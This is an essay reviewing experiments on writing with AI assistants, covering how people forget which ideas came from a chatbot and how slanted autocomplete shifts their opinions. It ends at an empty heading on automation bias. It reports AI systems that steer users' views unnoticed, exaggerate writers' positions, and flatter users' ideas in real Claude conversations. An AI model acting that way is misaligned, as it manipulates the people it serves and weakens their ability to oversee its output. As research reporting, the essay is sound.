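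Perfect and Stark found that improving an idea for someone over 65 had the same effect as improving it for oneself, which suggests that students didn't claim the improved ideas because they had adapted them to their own lives. In earlier experiments, the effect persisted when the researchers offered money for avoiding plagiarism, but it did not appear when people merely imagined an idea that someone else had improved. Perfect and Stark think people later confuse improving an idea with having one because the two feel much alike. If so, the analyst may have come to think of the cost comparison as her own more because she worked on it diligently than because of the keystroke.

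People also mistakenly credit their own ideas to others. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that most experiments had asked people to recall only their own ideas, so they couldn't measure this mistake. When the researchers also asked for a partner's ideas, people mistakenly listed their own ideas as the partner's more often than they claimed the partner's as their own, so people are not simply vain about their ideas. But the researchers also describe an earlier study in which claiming a partner's idea was the more common error for ideas that people had improved.

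### The AI Memory Gap

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) extended this research to chatbots in *The AI Memory Gap*. They gave 184 people in Britain and the United States eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and asked for five ideas of one to three words for each. Participants thought of the ideas themselves for half the problems and had to copy them from a chatbot for the other half. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again working alone for some and copying from the chatbot for others, so the study included every combination of human and AI ideas and sentences.

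About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences, without the original ideas, mixed with 20 they had never worked on. If they remembered working on a sentence, they said whether they had come up with the underlying idea on their own or with AI support, and answered the same question about the sentence itself. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the study would test their memory of their earlier work.

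Participants' odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 95 per cent lower when the AI supplied the idea and they wrote the sentence than when they did both themselves. The odds were 86 per cent lower when they supplied the idea and the AI wrote the sentence.

These figures are easy to misread because odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time has odds of 9, since she is right nine times for every mistake. If her odds fall by 95 per cent, to 0.45, her accuracy falls to 0.45 divided by 1.45, or about 31 per cent.

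The accuracies that Zindulka and colleagues estimated are easier to interpret.

| Idea from | Sentence from | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source | Confidence about the idea's source (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

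Participants were fairly good at remembering who had supplied what when the idea and the sentence came from the same source. They did worst when they had written a sentence about the AI's idea, scoring below chance.

### Which way the errors ran

Forgetting a source leads to absorption only when someone claims the AI's idea as her own. Attributing her own idea to the AI is also a mistake, but it might make her more suspicious of the idea. The test offered only two answers, so every wrong answer about an AI idea meant that the participant had claimed it. Participants therefore claimed about 62 per cent of the AI ideas they had written sentences about, and 21 per cent of those the AI had written sentences about. They attributed 36 per cent of their own ideas to the AI when it had written the sentence, but only 8 per cent when they had written it themselves. Averaged over both kinds of sentence,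 they claimed about four in ten of the AI's ideas and attributed about two in ten of their own to the AI.

One would expect this from Perfect and Stark's results, in which people tended to claim an idea if they had done the later work on it. A simpler explanation is that participants saw only the sentence during the test, so those who recognized their own writing might have assumed the idea was theirs too. Many seem to have done so, since who wrote the sentence changed the share of ideas that participants claimed by about 35 percentage points on average, almost as much as who supplied the idea.

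Source monitoring is largely inference, so this is relevant even if it reflects guesswork rather than false memory. The analyst would be in much the same position if she reread her memo before meeting the councillor, because she would find pages of her own reasoning about cost and no sign of where it started.

Zindulka and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate remembering from guessing. It estimated that when participants recognized a solution, they remembered the source of the idea 39 per cent of the time and the source of the sentence 62 per cent of the time. When they guessed, they tended to credit themselves with the ideas and the AI with the sentences. The researchers suggest that an idea feels like one's own because it has few distinctive details, while people associate fluent sentences with a chatbot. The model describes average behaviour and did not fit every pattern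 in the data, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. Still, it suggests that people could correctly suspect that the AI wrote a phrase and yet believe that the idea behind it was their own, even when the slant is in the idea, as it was in the night bus memo.

### Confidence in mistaken memories

Participants had little sense of when they were wrong about an idea's source. When they had written about an AI idea, they identified its source correctly only 38 per cent of the time, but their average confidence was 80 out of 100. The scale ran from "very unsure" to "very sure", so 80 doesn't mean they expected to be right 80 per cent of the time. Still, their confidence should have been higher when they were right, and in this condition it didn't reliably indicate whether they were. For solutions that were entirely their own, confidence was about 11 points higher when they were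 right than when they were wrong.

At the end, participants overestimated how many sources they had named correctly, by about 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for sentences. Those who thought they had done well on ideas had not reliably done better than the others. Someone who rechecked only the ideas she was unsure about would therefore miss many that had come from the AI.

Forgetting which ideas came from the AI matters for any rule that asks people to declare their AI use afterwards. In the University of Bayreuth press release *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka says that universities can't realistically expect students to declare this from memory, and recommends documenting the process from the start, which some writing tools already do.

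### How far the result extends

The press release describes accuracy as falling to 37.7 per cent after seven days. But the experiment didn't test participants on the first day, so it can't show how much they had forgotten and how much they had never registered. Either would be enough for people to mistake the AI's ideas for their own, but there would be time for a warning to help only if they had registered the source at first and forgotten it later.

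The study also used a separate chatbot rather than inline completion. Participants had to ask it for help and copy its answers, which should have left more clues about where an idea came from than pressing Tab does. Inline suggestions might therefore be harder to trace, though this experiment can't show whether they are. But the study's design may also have made confusion unusually likely. Participants switched back and forth between working alone and using the chatbot, and produced 40 short solutions in one session. Many of the ideas, such as "promote eco-friendly materials", might have occurred to almost anyone. The analyst, by contrast, had only one memo to remember, and she cared about it more than most people care about any one idea in an online study.

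The experiment also did not include a human partner, so it shows that people forget which ideas came from a chatbot, but not that they forget this more often than they would with a colleague.

Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, tested whether people notice on their own that something comes from an AI. They asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz, then showed them 84 trivia statements on simplified screenshots of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written content. In a surprise test, participants said which site each statement had come from. Someone who had forgotten that a statement came from ChatGPT, but remembered that it came from an AI, would tend to choose another AI site rather than an encyclopedia. The pattern of wrong answers can therefore show whether people remember the type of source.

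Participants barely remembered whether a statement came from an AI site or a human-written one. Metzger and colleagues estimated that people who had forgotten which site a statement came from had zero probability of remembering that it was an AI site. For human-written sites, the probability was 0.12. But participants also had almost no memory of the individual websites, although they recognized the statements well. They may simply have ignored sources, as people do when nothing depends on them. The experiment is good evidence that people don't automatically remember that information came from AI, but it provides little evidence about whether AI sources are especially forgettable. It also tested people who were reading, not writing.

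### Feeling little ownership of AI text

Other research seems to suggest the opposite, because people often feel that text an AI wrote for them isn't really theirs. Researchers call the feeling that something is "mine" psychological ownership. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) explains that this feeling doesn't depend on legal ownership.

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, asked 30 people to produce postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Each participant wrote one postcard alone, edited up to 30 words of a postcard written by the language model GPT-3, chose one of three GPT-3 postcards, and accepted one GPT-3 postcard without any choice. Participants tended to think that all three kinds of AI postcard belonged to the AI. Yet when they published the postcards on a website with a blank author field, no more than seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for any one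 kind. Draxler and colleagues call this gap the AI ghostwriter effect.

Part of this came from the form. In a second study, 96 people chose authors from a list that included "AI", and 71 of them credited it, while 79 credited a fictional human ghostwriter called Sasha. Feelings of ownership were only weakly related to whether people credited the AI, with a correlation of 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match. People can therefore put their names to a text without feeling that it is theirs, so a signature is poor evidence that they have absorbed the AI's ideas.

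These results conflict less with the AI Memory Gap than they seem to. Draxler and colleagues asked about ownership soon after the AI had written an entire postcard, while Zindulka and colleagues found the most confusion a week after people had built on an AI's idea. When the AI had supplied both the idea and the sentence, participants in the second study also mostly knew it. Small contributions from users also seem to increase their sense of ownership. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites an experiment in which people felt more ownership of AI suggestions when they added the suggestions to a text by hand than when the software inserted them automatically.

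A person can probably feel that an idea isn't quite hers and still remember it as her own a week later. Zindulka and colleagues cite a brainstorming study in which using a chatbot reduced people's feeling of ownership, yet participants in their own study claimed many of a chatbot's ideas a week later. However, the two studies involved different people doing different tasks. For a firmer answer, researchers would need to ask the same people how much an idea feels like their own on the day, and where it came from some weeks later.

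A weak feeling of ownership might help a writer reconsider an AI suggestion while she is drafting. But it does little to help her question the suggestion in a meeting two weeks later if she has forgotten that feeling.

### Whether forgetting the source makes people less critical

Even if people often mistake an AI's ideas for their own, this harms oversight only if they then examine those ideas less carefully. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) provides the closest evidence. The researchers asked 237 people to solve five logic problems and explain their answers, then showed them answers and explanations that supposedly came from other people. For one problem, the researchers secretly switched the labels, so that each participant saw their own answer and explanation presented as someone else's, next to a different answer that they had supposedly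 given.

About half the participants later said that they had noticed. Of the others, 56 per cent rejected their own argument, which had satisfied them earlier, when it seemed to come from someone else. In a second experiment, 58 per cent did so. They were fairly discerning. In the first experiment, they rejected 66 per cent of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41 per cent of those for right ones.

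This supports the idea that people are less critical of their own thoughts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ownership, because the swap changed both whose argument it seemed to be and which answer the participant thought she was defending. Trouche and colleagues suggest that people check an argument only superficially whenever they agree with its conclusion, whoever reached it. The analyst found the cost comparison sensible when she first saw it, so on this account she might not have examined it more closely even if she had remembered that it came from the software.

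Trouche and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, who asked people for their views on moral questions, secretly reversed some of the answers, and then asked them to explain their position. More than half of the participants often missed the switch and gave coherent, detailed arguments for the opposite of what they had said. A person's ability to argue fluently for a view is therefore weak evidence that the view was originally their own.

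Even knowing the source may not protect people much. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Most participants believed the label they saw. The messages raised support by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels didn't significantly change this effect or how accurate people thought the message was.

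If people respond to a message the same way whether or not they know an AI wrote it, they may lose little by forgetting that it did. But the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages, so suspicious readers had less to catch. Other studies have found that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people judged the same arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written.

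None of these experiments shows that people who forget an idea came from an AI become less critical of it. Comparing people who forgot with people who remembered wouldn't show this either, because those who remembered might have been paying more attention from the start. Researchers could instead give writers slanted suggestions, wait a few weeks, and then remind a random half of them which phrases had come from the software. If the reminded writers found more faults in those phrases, forgetting would be part of the reason the others found fewer. But the reminded writers might also find fewer faults, since people who trust the software more than themselves could check a phrase less carefully once they know it came from the software.

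## Do built-in suggestions change what people believe?

Forgetting where a phrase came from would matter much less if the phrase didn't change the writer's opinions. The analyst could have used the software's words about cost in her memo and still thought the night bus was about the cleaners. Earlier studies had suggested that a biased writing assistant can change the tone of film and restaurant reviews. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) gave the first evidence that such an assistant can also change people's opinions on a public issue.

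In one experiment, researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post on a mock discussion page about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without AI help. The others had an inline assistant built on GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. About a second and a half after a writer paused, the assistant's suggestion appeared in grey, and the writer could press Tab to accept it one word at a time.

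Five hundred other people then judged which side each sentence took. People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28 per cent of their sentences and bad in 38 per cent. Compared with them, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Their opinions shifted too. In a survey after the writing task, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions about as much in the other direction. Relative to the usual variation between people, the shift in opinions was less than half the size of the shift in the texts.

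Some of the shift in the texts came from haste. Participants who finished in under 160 seconds moved 0.38 points towards the assistant's side, on a scale from −1 to 1. But those who spent four to six minutes still moved 0.20 points, though they had plenty of time to write the five sentences required. Most participants did much of the writing themselves. They took only 11.5 per cent of their sentences whole from the assistant, and about a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions.

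Few participants noticed the slant. Those who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, and 30 per cent of them said the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 10 per cent of those who agreed with it. This fits the view of Mercier and the other sceptics that people check what they hear against what they already believe. But more than half of the participants who disagreed with the assistant still called it balanced, and only about a fifth of them thought it had affected their argument.

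The experiment covered only one topic, and the researchers didn't ask participants for their prior opinions until afterwards, when the assistant had influenced those answers too. The experiment also couldn't show whether the help with writing mattered, because participants might have changed their views just as much by reading the same arguments.

### Larger experiments with a comparison group

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) addressed these problems in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

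In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggested completions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. Another group read the AI's arguments as a fixed list and then wrote without the tool. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed questions about testing with unrelated ones to hide the study's topic.

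On a five-point scale, people who used the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. A group would shift by half a point if half its members moved one full point and the rest didn't move. The tool also had a stronger effect than the list. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the tool works partly by leading people to put biased viewpoints into their own writing.

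That is plausible, but attention could explain some of the difference. A participant can skim a list, whereas a completion appears just when she is looking at the cursor and doesn't know what to write next. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing the same completions at the same moments to people who cannot accept them.

The second experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task. Its 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. For those who used the AI tool, GPT-4 supplied completions that leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. For example, someone writing about whether the death penalty should be legal might see a suggestion that it should not be. Participants who used the tool moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's side, while those who wrote alone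 didn't move.

This is the strongest evidence so far that inline suggestions can change opinions. People have long argued about the death penalty, so the effect isn't limited to questions that participants had never considered. Most participants again thought the AI was reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

Neither research team compared the assistant with a colleague offering the same phrases, so the experiments can't show that AI suggestions are more dangerous than the same suggestions from a person.

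### Warnings that didn't help

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others right after they finished. Neither warning reduced the shift in participants' views. "Nothing helped," says Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

The team had expected the warnings to work because, as Williams-Ceci explains in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, earlier research had found that warning people about misinformation, or debriefing them afterward, can protect them from believing it. But someone warned about false news can look for a false claim, and a slanted completion may not contain one. If a notice had told the analyst that her software favoured budget language, she might have watched for an outrageous suggestion,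 such as charging the cleaners double. She could still have accepted the comparison with daytime routes because it was reasonable.

Participants' opinions had still shifted after the debriefing, even though it came minutes after they wrote, when they had had little time to forget which words the assistant had suggested. An idea can therefore affect people even when they remember its source. Consistent with this, Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling a message as AI-written didn't make it less persuasive.

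This result doesn't rule out a small benefit, and the experiment tested only particular warnings, given once. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside the biased suggestion to have any effect.

### Writing by reacting

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens while someone is writing, which surveys before and after the task can't show. The researchers had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then immediately played each session back to them and asked what they had been thinking at each point. They also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. That analysis shows how the earlier effect came about, but it isn't an independent replication.

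The researchers describe a pattern they call reactive writing, in which people start by judging the AI's suggestions instead of starting from their own ideas. It begins with attention capture, when a writer pauses to think, a suggestion appears in grey text, and she reads it. The software treats the pause as a sign that she needs help, although writers are often having an idea when they pause. One participant had been framing a sentence in her mind when the suggestion arrived. Another said, "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing."

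The writer then decides whether to include the suggestion, mostly by asking whether she agrees with it. This is much easier than working out her own view, and suggestions pass the test easily. One participant had planned to write "more on the positives" of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The analyst could have said the same about the cost per passenger. Some participants also took polished prose as a sign of expertise, and one began pressing Tab before reading to the end of the sentence.

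Finally, the writer makes the suggestion her own by shortening it, swapping "however" for "but", or adding an example from her life, but she usually keeps the underlying idea. One participant accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people and then felt he ought to explain why he had said it, so he wrote about his own experience. People in experiments by Perfect and Stark similarly improved someone else's idea, and a week later they often remembered it as their own.

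In the session records, participants with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. Bhat and colleagues estimate that the pauses of people writing alone would have put suggestions on screen for only 72 seconds. Users therefore probably spent at least about 40 seconds reading and judging suggestions, which took up much of the effort they saved on composing.

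The suggestions also affected what people wrote about. Bhat and colleagues sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics. When a participant saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in her essay were about four times as high. When the researchers counted only words she had typed herself, the odds were 1.65 times as high. If a topic had a 20 per cent chance of appearing without a suggestion, the first increase would raise that chance to 50 per cent and the second would raise it to 29 per cent.

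These figures partly reflect the writer's influence on the suggestions, since a completion continues what the writer has already typed. Someone who starts a sentence about bullying will get suggestions about bullying. The comparison between groups is more convincing, because each person's assistant was assigned at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and those with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections.

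Bhat and colleagues compare this to the influence of newspapers, which are said to influence what people think about more than what they think. The comparison fits the night bus example well. The software brought up cost without recommending that the route be cut, and the analyst reached that recommendation herself.

Participants still felt in charge throughout, because they could reject or rewrite anything. One said the assistant hadn't influenced him, since he had chosen not to use some of its suggestions. Participants did have this control, but only over the suggestions that appeared. Turning down one sentence doesn't reject the assistant's choice of subject, and it doesn't give the writer a chance to accept ideas she was never shown.

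The interviews are limited too, because people are good at explaining things they didn't decide, as the experiment by Hall and his colleagues with reversed moral opinions showed, and watching a replay doesn't tell them what they would have written without the assistant. Their accounts of interrupted thoughts seem more trustworthy than those of why they accepted a sentence, because an interruption is easier to notice than a motive. The assistant also pushed users unusually hard, with frequent suggestions that nearly all favored one side.

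### People who accepted nothing

About 30 per cent of the tool's users in the first experiment on standardized testing accepted no suggested words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci takes this to mean that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough" to shift opinions. If so, the analyst could have ignored every suggested phrase and still ended up thinking about the bus in terms of cost.

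The result needs careful interpretation because these people chose not to accept any suggestions. The researchers assigned the tool at random, but participants decided whether to use it, and those who declined may already have differed from the rest. Suppose that 30% of people are confident supporters of testing, with an average opinion of 4 out of 5, and that the other 70% average 3. A group writing alone will average 3.3. If only the confident supporters decline every suggestion, because they already know what to say, the people who accepted nothing will average 4. The tool will seem to have raised their average by 0.7 points even though it didn't change anyone's opinion.

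The comparison could also understate the shift. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of what it suggested. If most of those who declined were opponents of testing, they would have started out further from the AI's position than the average person, so comparing them with everyone who wrote alone would hide part of any real shift. This seems the likelier error, which makes the finding more impressive than it first looks. A fair comparison would include only the people who wrote alone and would have declined every suggestion, but nobody can identify them.

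Measuring opinions beforehand helps because researchers can then compare each person's later opinions with her earlier ones. Scientific American reports that people who didn't use the suggested text also moved towards the AI's position across topics. Even so, something else about those people might have made their opinions more likely to change.

Writers can also take ideas from a suggestion without accepting any of its words. In interviews by Bhat and colleagues, one writer rejected a suggestion and then wanted to put his own "spin" on it. Others disliked a suggestion so much that they argued against it, so they still wrote about the AI's subject. A trained writer tried to type fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing. A count of Tab presses would put all of these writers in the same group, even though the assistant hardly affected the trained writer's essay and did affect the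 others.

### Three explanations for the change of mind

Good arguments from the assistant would be the simplest explanation, but Jakesch and colleagues doubt that they account for the whole effect. Their participants' writing leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas arguments should persuade people gradually. This isn't very strong evidence, since a person can accept a slanted first sentence without yet believing it. The weaker effect of the fixed list is a better reason to think that something beyond the arguments influenced participants.

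Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her team had not designed its experiments to identify how suggestions change people's beliefs, but she named three possible explanations from older research on how writing changes attitudes.

One possible explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions clash with their beliefs. They can relieve it by changing the belief. For example, a teacher who dislikes standardized tests might see that her essay praises them and adjust her stated opinion to match. This requires her to notice the clash at some level, and there is little sign that participants did. Most had accepted only suggestions they could agree with. One person interviewed for *Reactive Writers* did notice that he had moved away from his neutral position, but he said he was "fine with it", so he doesn't seem to have felt discomfort.

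Another possible explanation is self-perception. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people with weak or unclear attitudes infer what they think partly from their own behaviour, as an outsider would. On this account, the analyst reads four pages about cost under her own name and concludes that she cares about cost. She needn't feel any discomfort or notice anything odd. But if this explanation is right, a person who learns that a biased tool supplied part of her essay should treat the essay as weaker evidence of her views, and the debriefing made no difference. One possible reply is that participants believed they had accepted only what they agreed with, so the essay still seemed to show what they thought.

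The last explanation is biased scanning. When asked her opinion, a person searches her memory for relevant considerations, and those she has used recently come to mind more easily. After ten minutes of writing about the benefits of testing, she thinks of benefits, and telling her that the tool was biased doesn't supply the drawbacks she missed. This explanation also covers people who accepted no suggestions, because reading a suggestion and thinking about it may be enough to bring an idea to mind. It can explain why the list had a weaker effect if people remember points better after working them into an essay.

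Biased scanning therefore fits the results best, but it is easy to fit an explanation to results that are already known, and all three processes could be operating together. A direct test would have half of the writers read reasons for the opposing view just before the survey. Their opinions should move most of the way back if biased scanning caused the shift, but the shift should mostly remain if they are inferring their opinions from their essays, because the essays haven't changed.

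What to do about the problem would depend on which explanation is right. Under biased scanning, the analyst needs someone to mention the cleaners before she finishes, and she doesn't need to be told that software suggested the cost comparison. The effect might also fade once she moves on to other work, whereas under self-perception it could return each time she opens the memo.

### How far the experiments reach

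In all of these experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant. When Jakesch and colleagues checked the full sentences that their assistant suggested, 86 per cent supported the intended side. A single hidden instruction had not been enough, because GPT-3's suggestions tended to follow the writer's view whenever she argued firmly for the opposite side. The researchers therefore added a second instruction just before her latest sentence. An ordinary assistant's suggestions would presumably also follow the view of a writer who had already taken a position. The analyst had not yet taken one, so the software had only half a sentence to work from.

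The experiments also used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations behind the models people use now. Newer models write better, and participants gave good prose as a reason for accepting suggestions. But companies now train their models to be more even-handed, as OpenAI's rules on objectivity illustrate. These changes have opposite effects on how much suggestions influence people, and the experiments can't show which matters more.

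Participants also reported their opinions only in the same study session, so nobody knows what they thought a month later. Jakesch and colleagues judged that the shift in their own study was probably temporary. If such shifts disappear overnight, they can't explain why the analyst was still defending the cost comparison after two weeks, though rereading her memo might. But even a temporary shift can have lasting results when someone makes a recommendation the same afternoon. People also use real assistants every day, and only a longer study could show whether repeated small shifts add up or stop having any effect once users have absorbed the slant.

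### A slant that nobody planted

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write as a historian and teacher, without telling it to take sides. Further groups read GPT-4o summaries with a deliberate liberal or conservative framing. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

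Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion (1–5) | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no framing requested | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |

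(The differences come from unrounded averages.) The ordinary summaries moved opinions roughly half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. An average difference of 0.10 would result if one reader in ten moved by a full point. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound for somebody who often asks chatbots for facts.

The result for ordinary summaries is fragile. It was statistically significant across all readers, but there was no reliable effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analyzed separately. The study also measured the model's slant against Wikipedia, whose editors make choices of emphasis too, so it can't show which account was closer to neutral. The participants were also reading an answer rather than writing. The study does show that accurate text can move opinions through framing alone,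 and that a model can supply such framing without being asked. In further checks, GPT-4o tended to frame a wide range of similar events liberally, even with simpler instructions.

### What readers take a writer to believe

An assistant can also misrepresent a writer's opinion without changing it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in Britain for their views on political proposals. Participants rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then used the rating, the reasons or the paragraph to write a new paragraph, which the participant edited until it reflected their opinion. The researchers did not deliberately slant the AI's writing.

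Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, and mostly in small ways. They preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On 100-point scales, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. All three models had much the same effect. The effect was smaller, but still present, when the AI had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

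Most writers had said they wouldn't want an AI to make them look more extreme, yet they approved text that did. This is troubling for oversight because these writers were well placed to notice the change. Unlike the analyst, they had worked out and expressed their view before they saw the AI's version, and they were explicitly asked to edit it.

On a more charitable reading, some of the AI's paragraphs may have expressed the writers' opinions better than their own paragraphs did. The researchers measured how far the AI's paragraph departed from what the writer had written, not from her actual opinion, and some people write weakly about views they hold strongly. When writers preferred the AI's version, just over half the time they said it reflected their opinion better than their own.

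In a follow-up with 669 new writers, a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme also had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred it. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help either. The researchers cut the effect on extremity by about half by generating several paragraphs and using trained models to pick the one whose apparent position was closest to the writer's. But writers then preferred the AI's text only 49 per cent of the time, down from 59 per cent, perhaps partly because this method also made them seem less confident and clear.

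The study tested whether the paragraphs changed readers' opinions, but not whether the writers changed their own minds. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the human ones. This advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had changed the impression of the writer most, and absent where it had changed it least. Röttger and colleagues suggest that this distortion makes the paragraphs more persuasive. However, the AI changed the impression most when the original writing was weak, so the larger advantage may partly reflect poorer human paragraphs in that group.

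### Signs of influence in real conversations

In experiments, people write with an assistant they didn't choose, about a topic they may not care about. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain, two of the four researchers, worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had Claude models classify the conversations and summarize the patterns.

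They looked for conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't true to her own values, or with actions that don't fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might tell her that the forest is only scrubland, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position. Or she might know all the facts but, through talking to the AI, gradually come to think that economic needs should outweigh the environment, without realizing that her view had changed. This last case is very close to the analyst's, which involves a bus instead of a forest.

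Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

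The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In about one conversation in 5,600, a user had acted on the AI's words in a way that didn't fit their values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". These people had used the AI's words without much scrutiny and then disowned them, rather than absorbing them. In roughly one conversation in 2,100, a user had adopted distorted beliefs. These cases are closer to absorption, because most of the users went on believing. The most common pattern, though, was an assistant flattering ideas that users had brought to it, so many of the ideas probably didn't start with the AI.

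The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements. They warn against taking comfort from this, because their method could detect such a case only if the user recognized the harm and said so in the same conversation. Someone who has adopted the AI's values has no reason to complain, so the method would miss people like the analyst even if there were thousands of them.

The classification was also fairly loose. The researchers report that more than 95 per cent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. If a person rated a conversation mild and Claude rated it moderate, that would not count as a disagreement.

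In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to conversations in general, which is a problem for companies that train their models on what users like. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. It sometimes scored the riskier answer higher, even though its developers had trained it to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers.

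## Do users miss errors and slanted output they would otherwise catch?

An AI assistant can shift people's opinions without making them worse at spotting false statements. To test whether it does both, researchers have to give people wrong advice on questions that have right answers, and to know how they would have answered without it. If a physician accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI but would have made the same mistake alone, the AI hasn't weakened her oversight.

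### Automation bias before chatbots

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among clinicians who used decision-support software. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes two earlier reviews. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed the errors to how people divide their attention. Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies mostly of clinical software, and concluded that relying on it too heavily can lead people to adopt wrong judgements.

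Expertise only partly protects users from wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. These differences overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, since right ones presumably improved accuracy, but very experienced radiologists seem very unlikely to get more than half of these mammograms wrong by themselves.

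### Cognitive surrender

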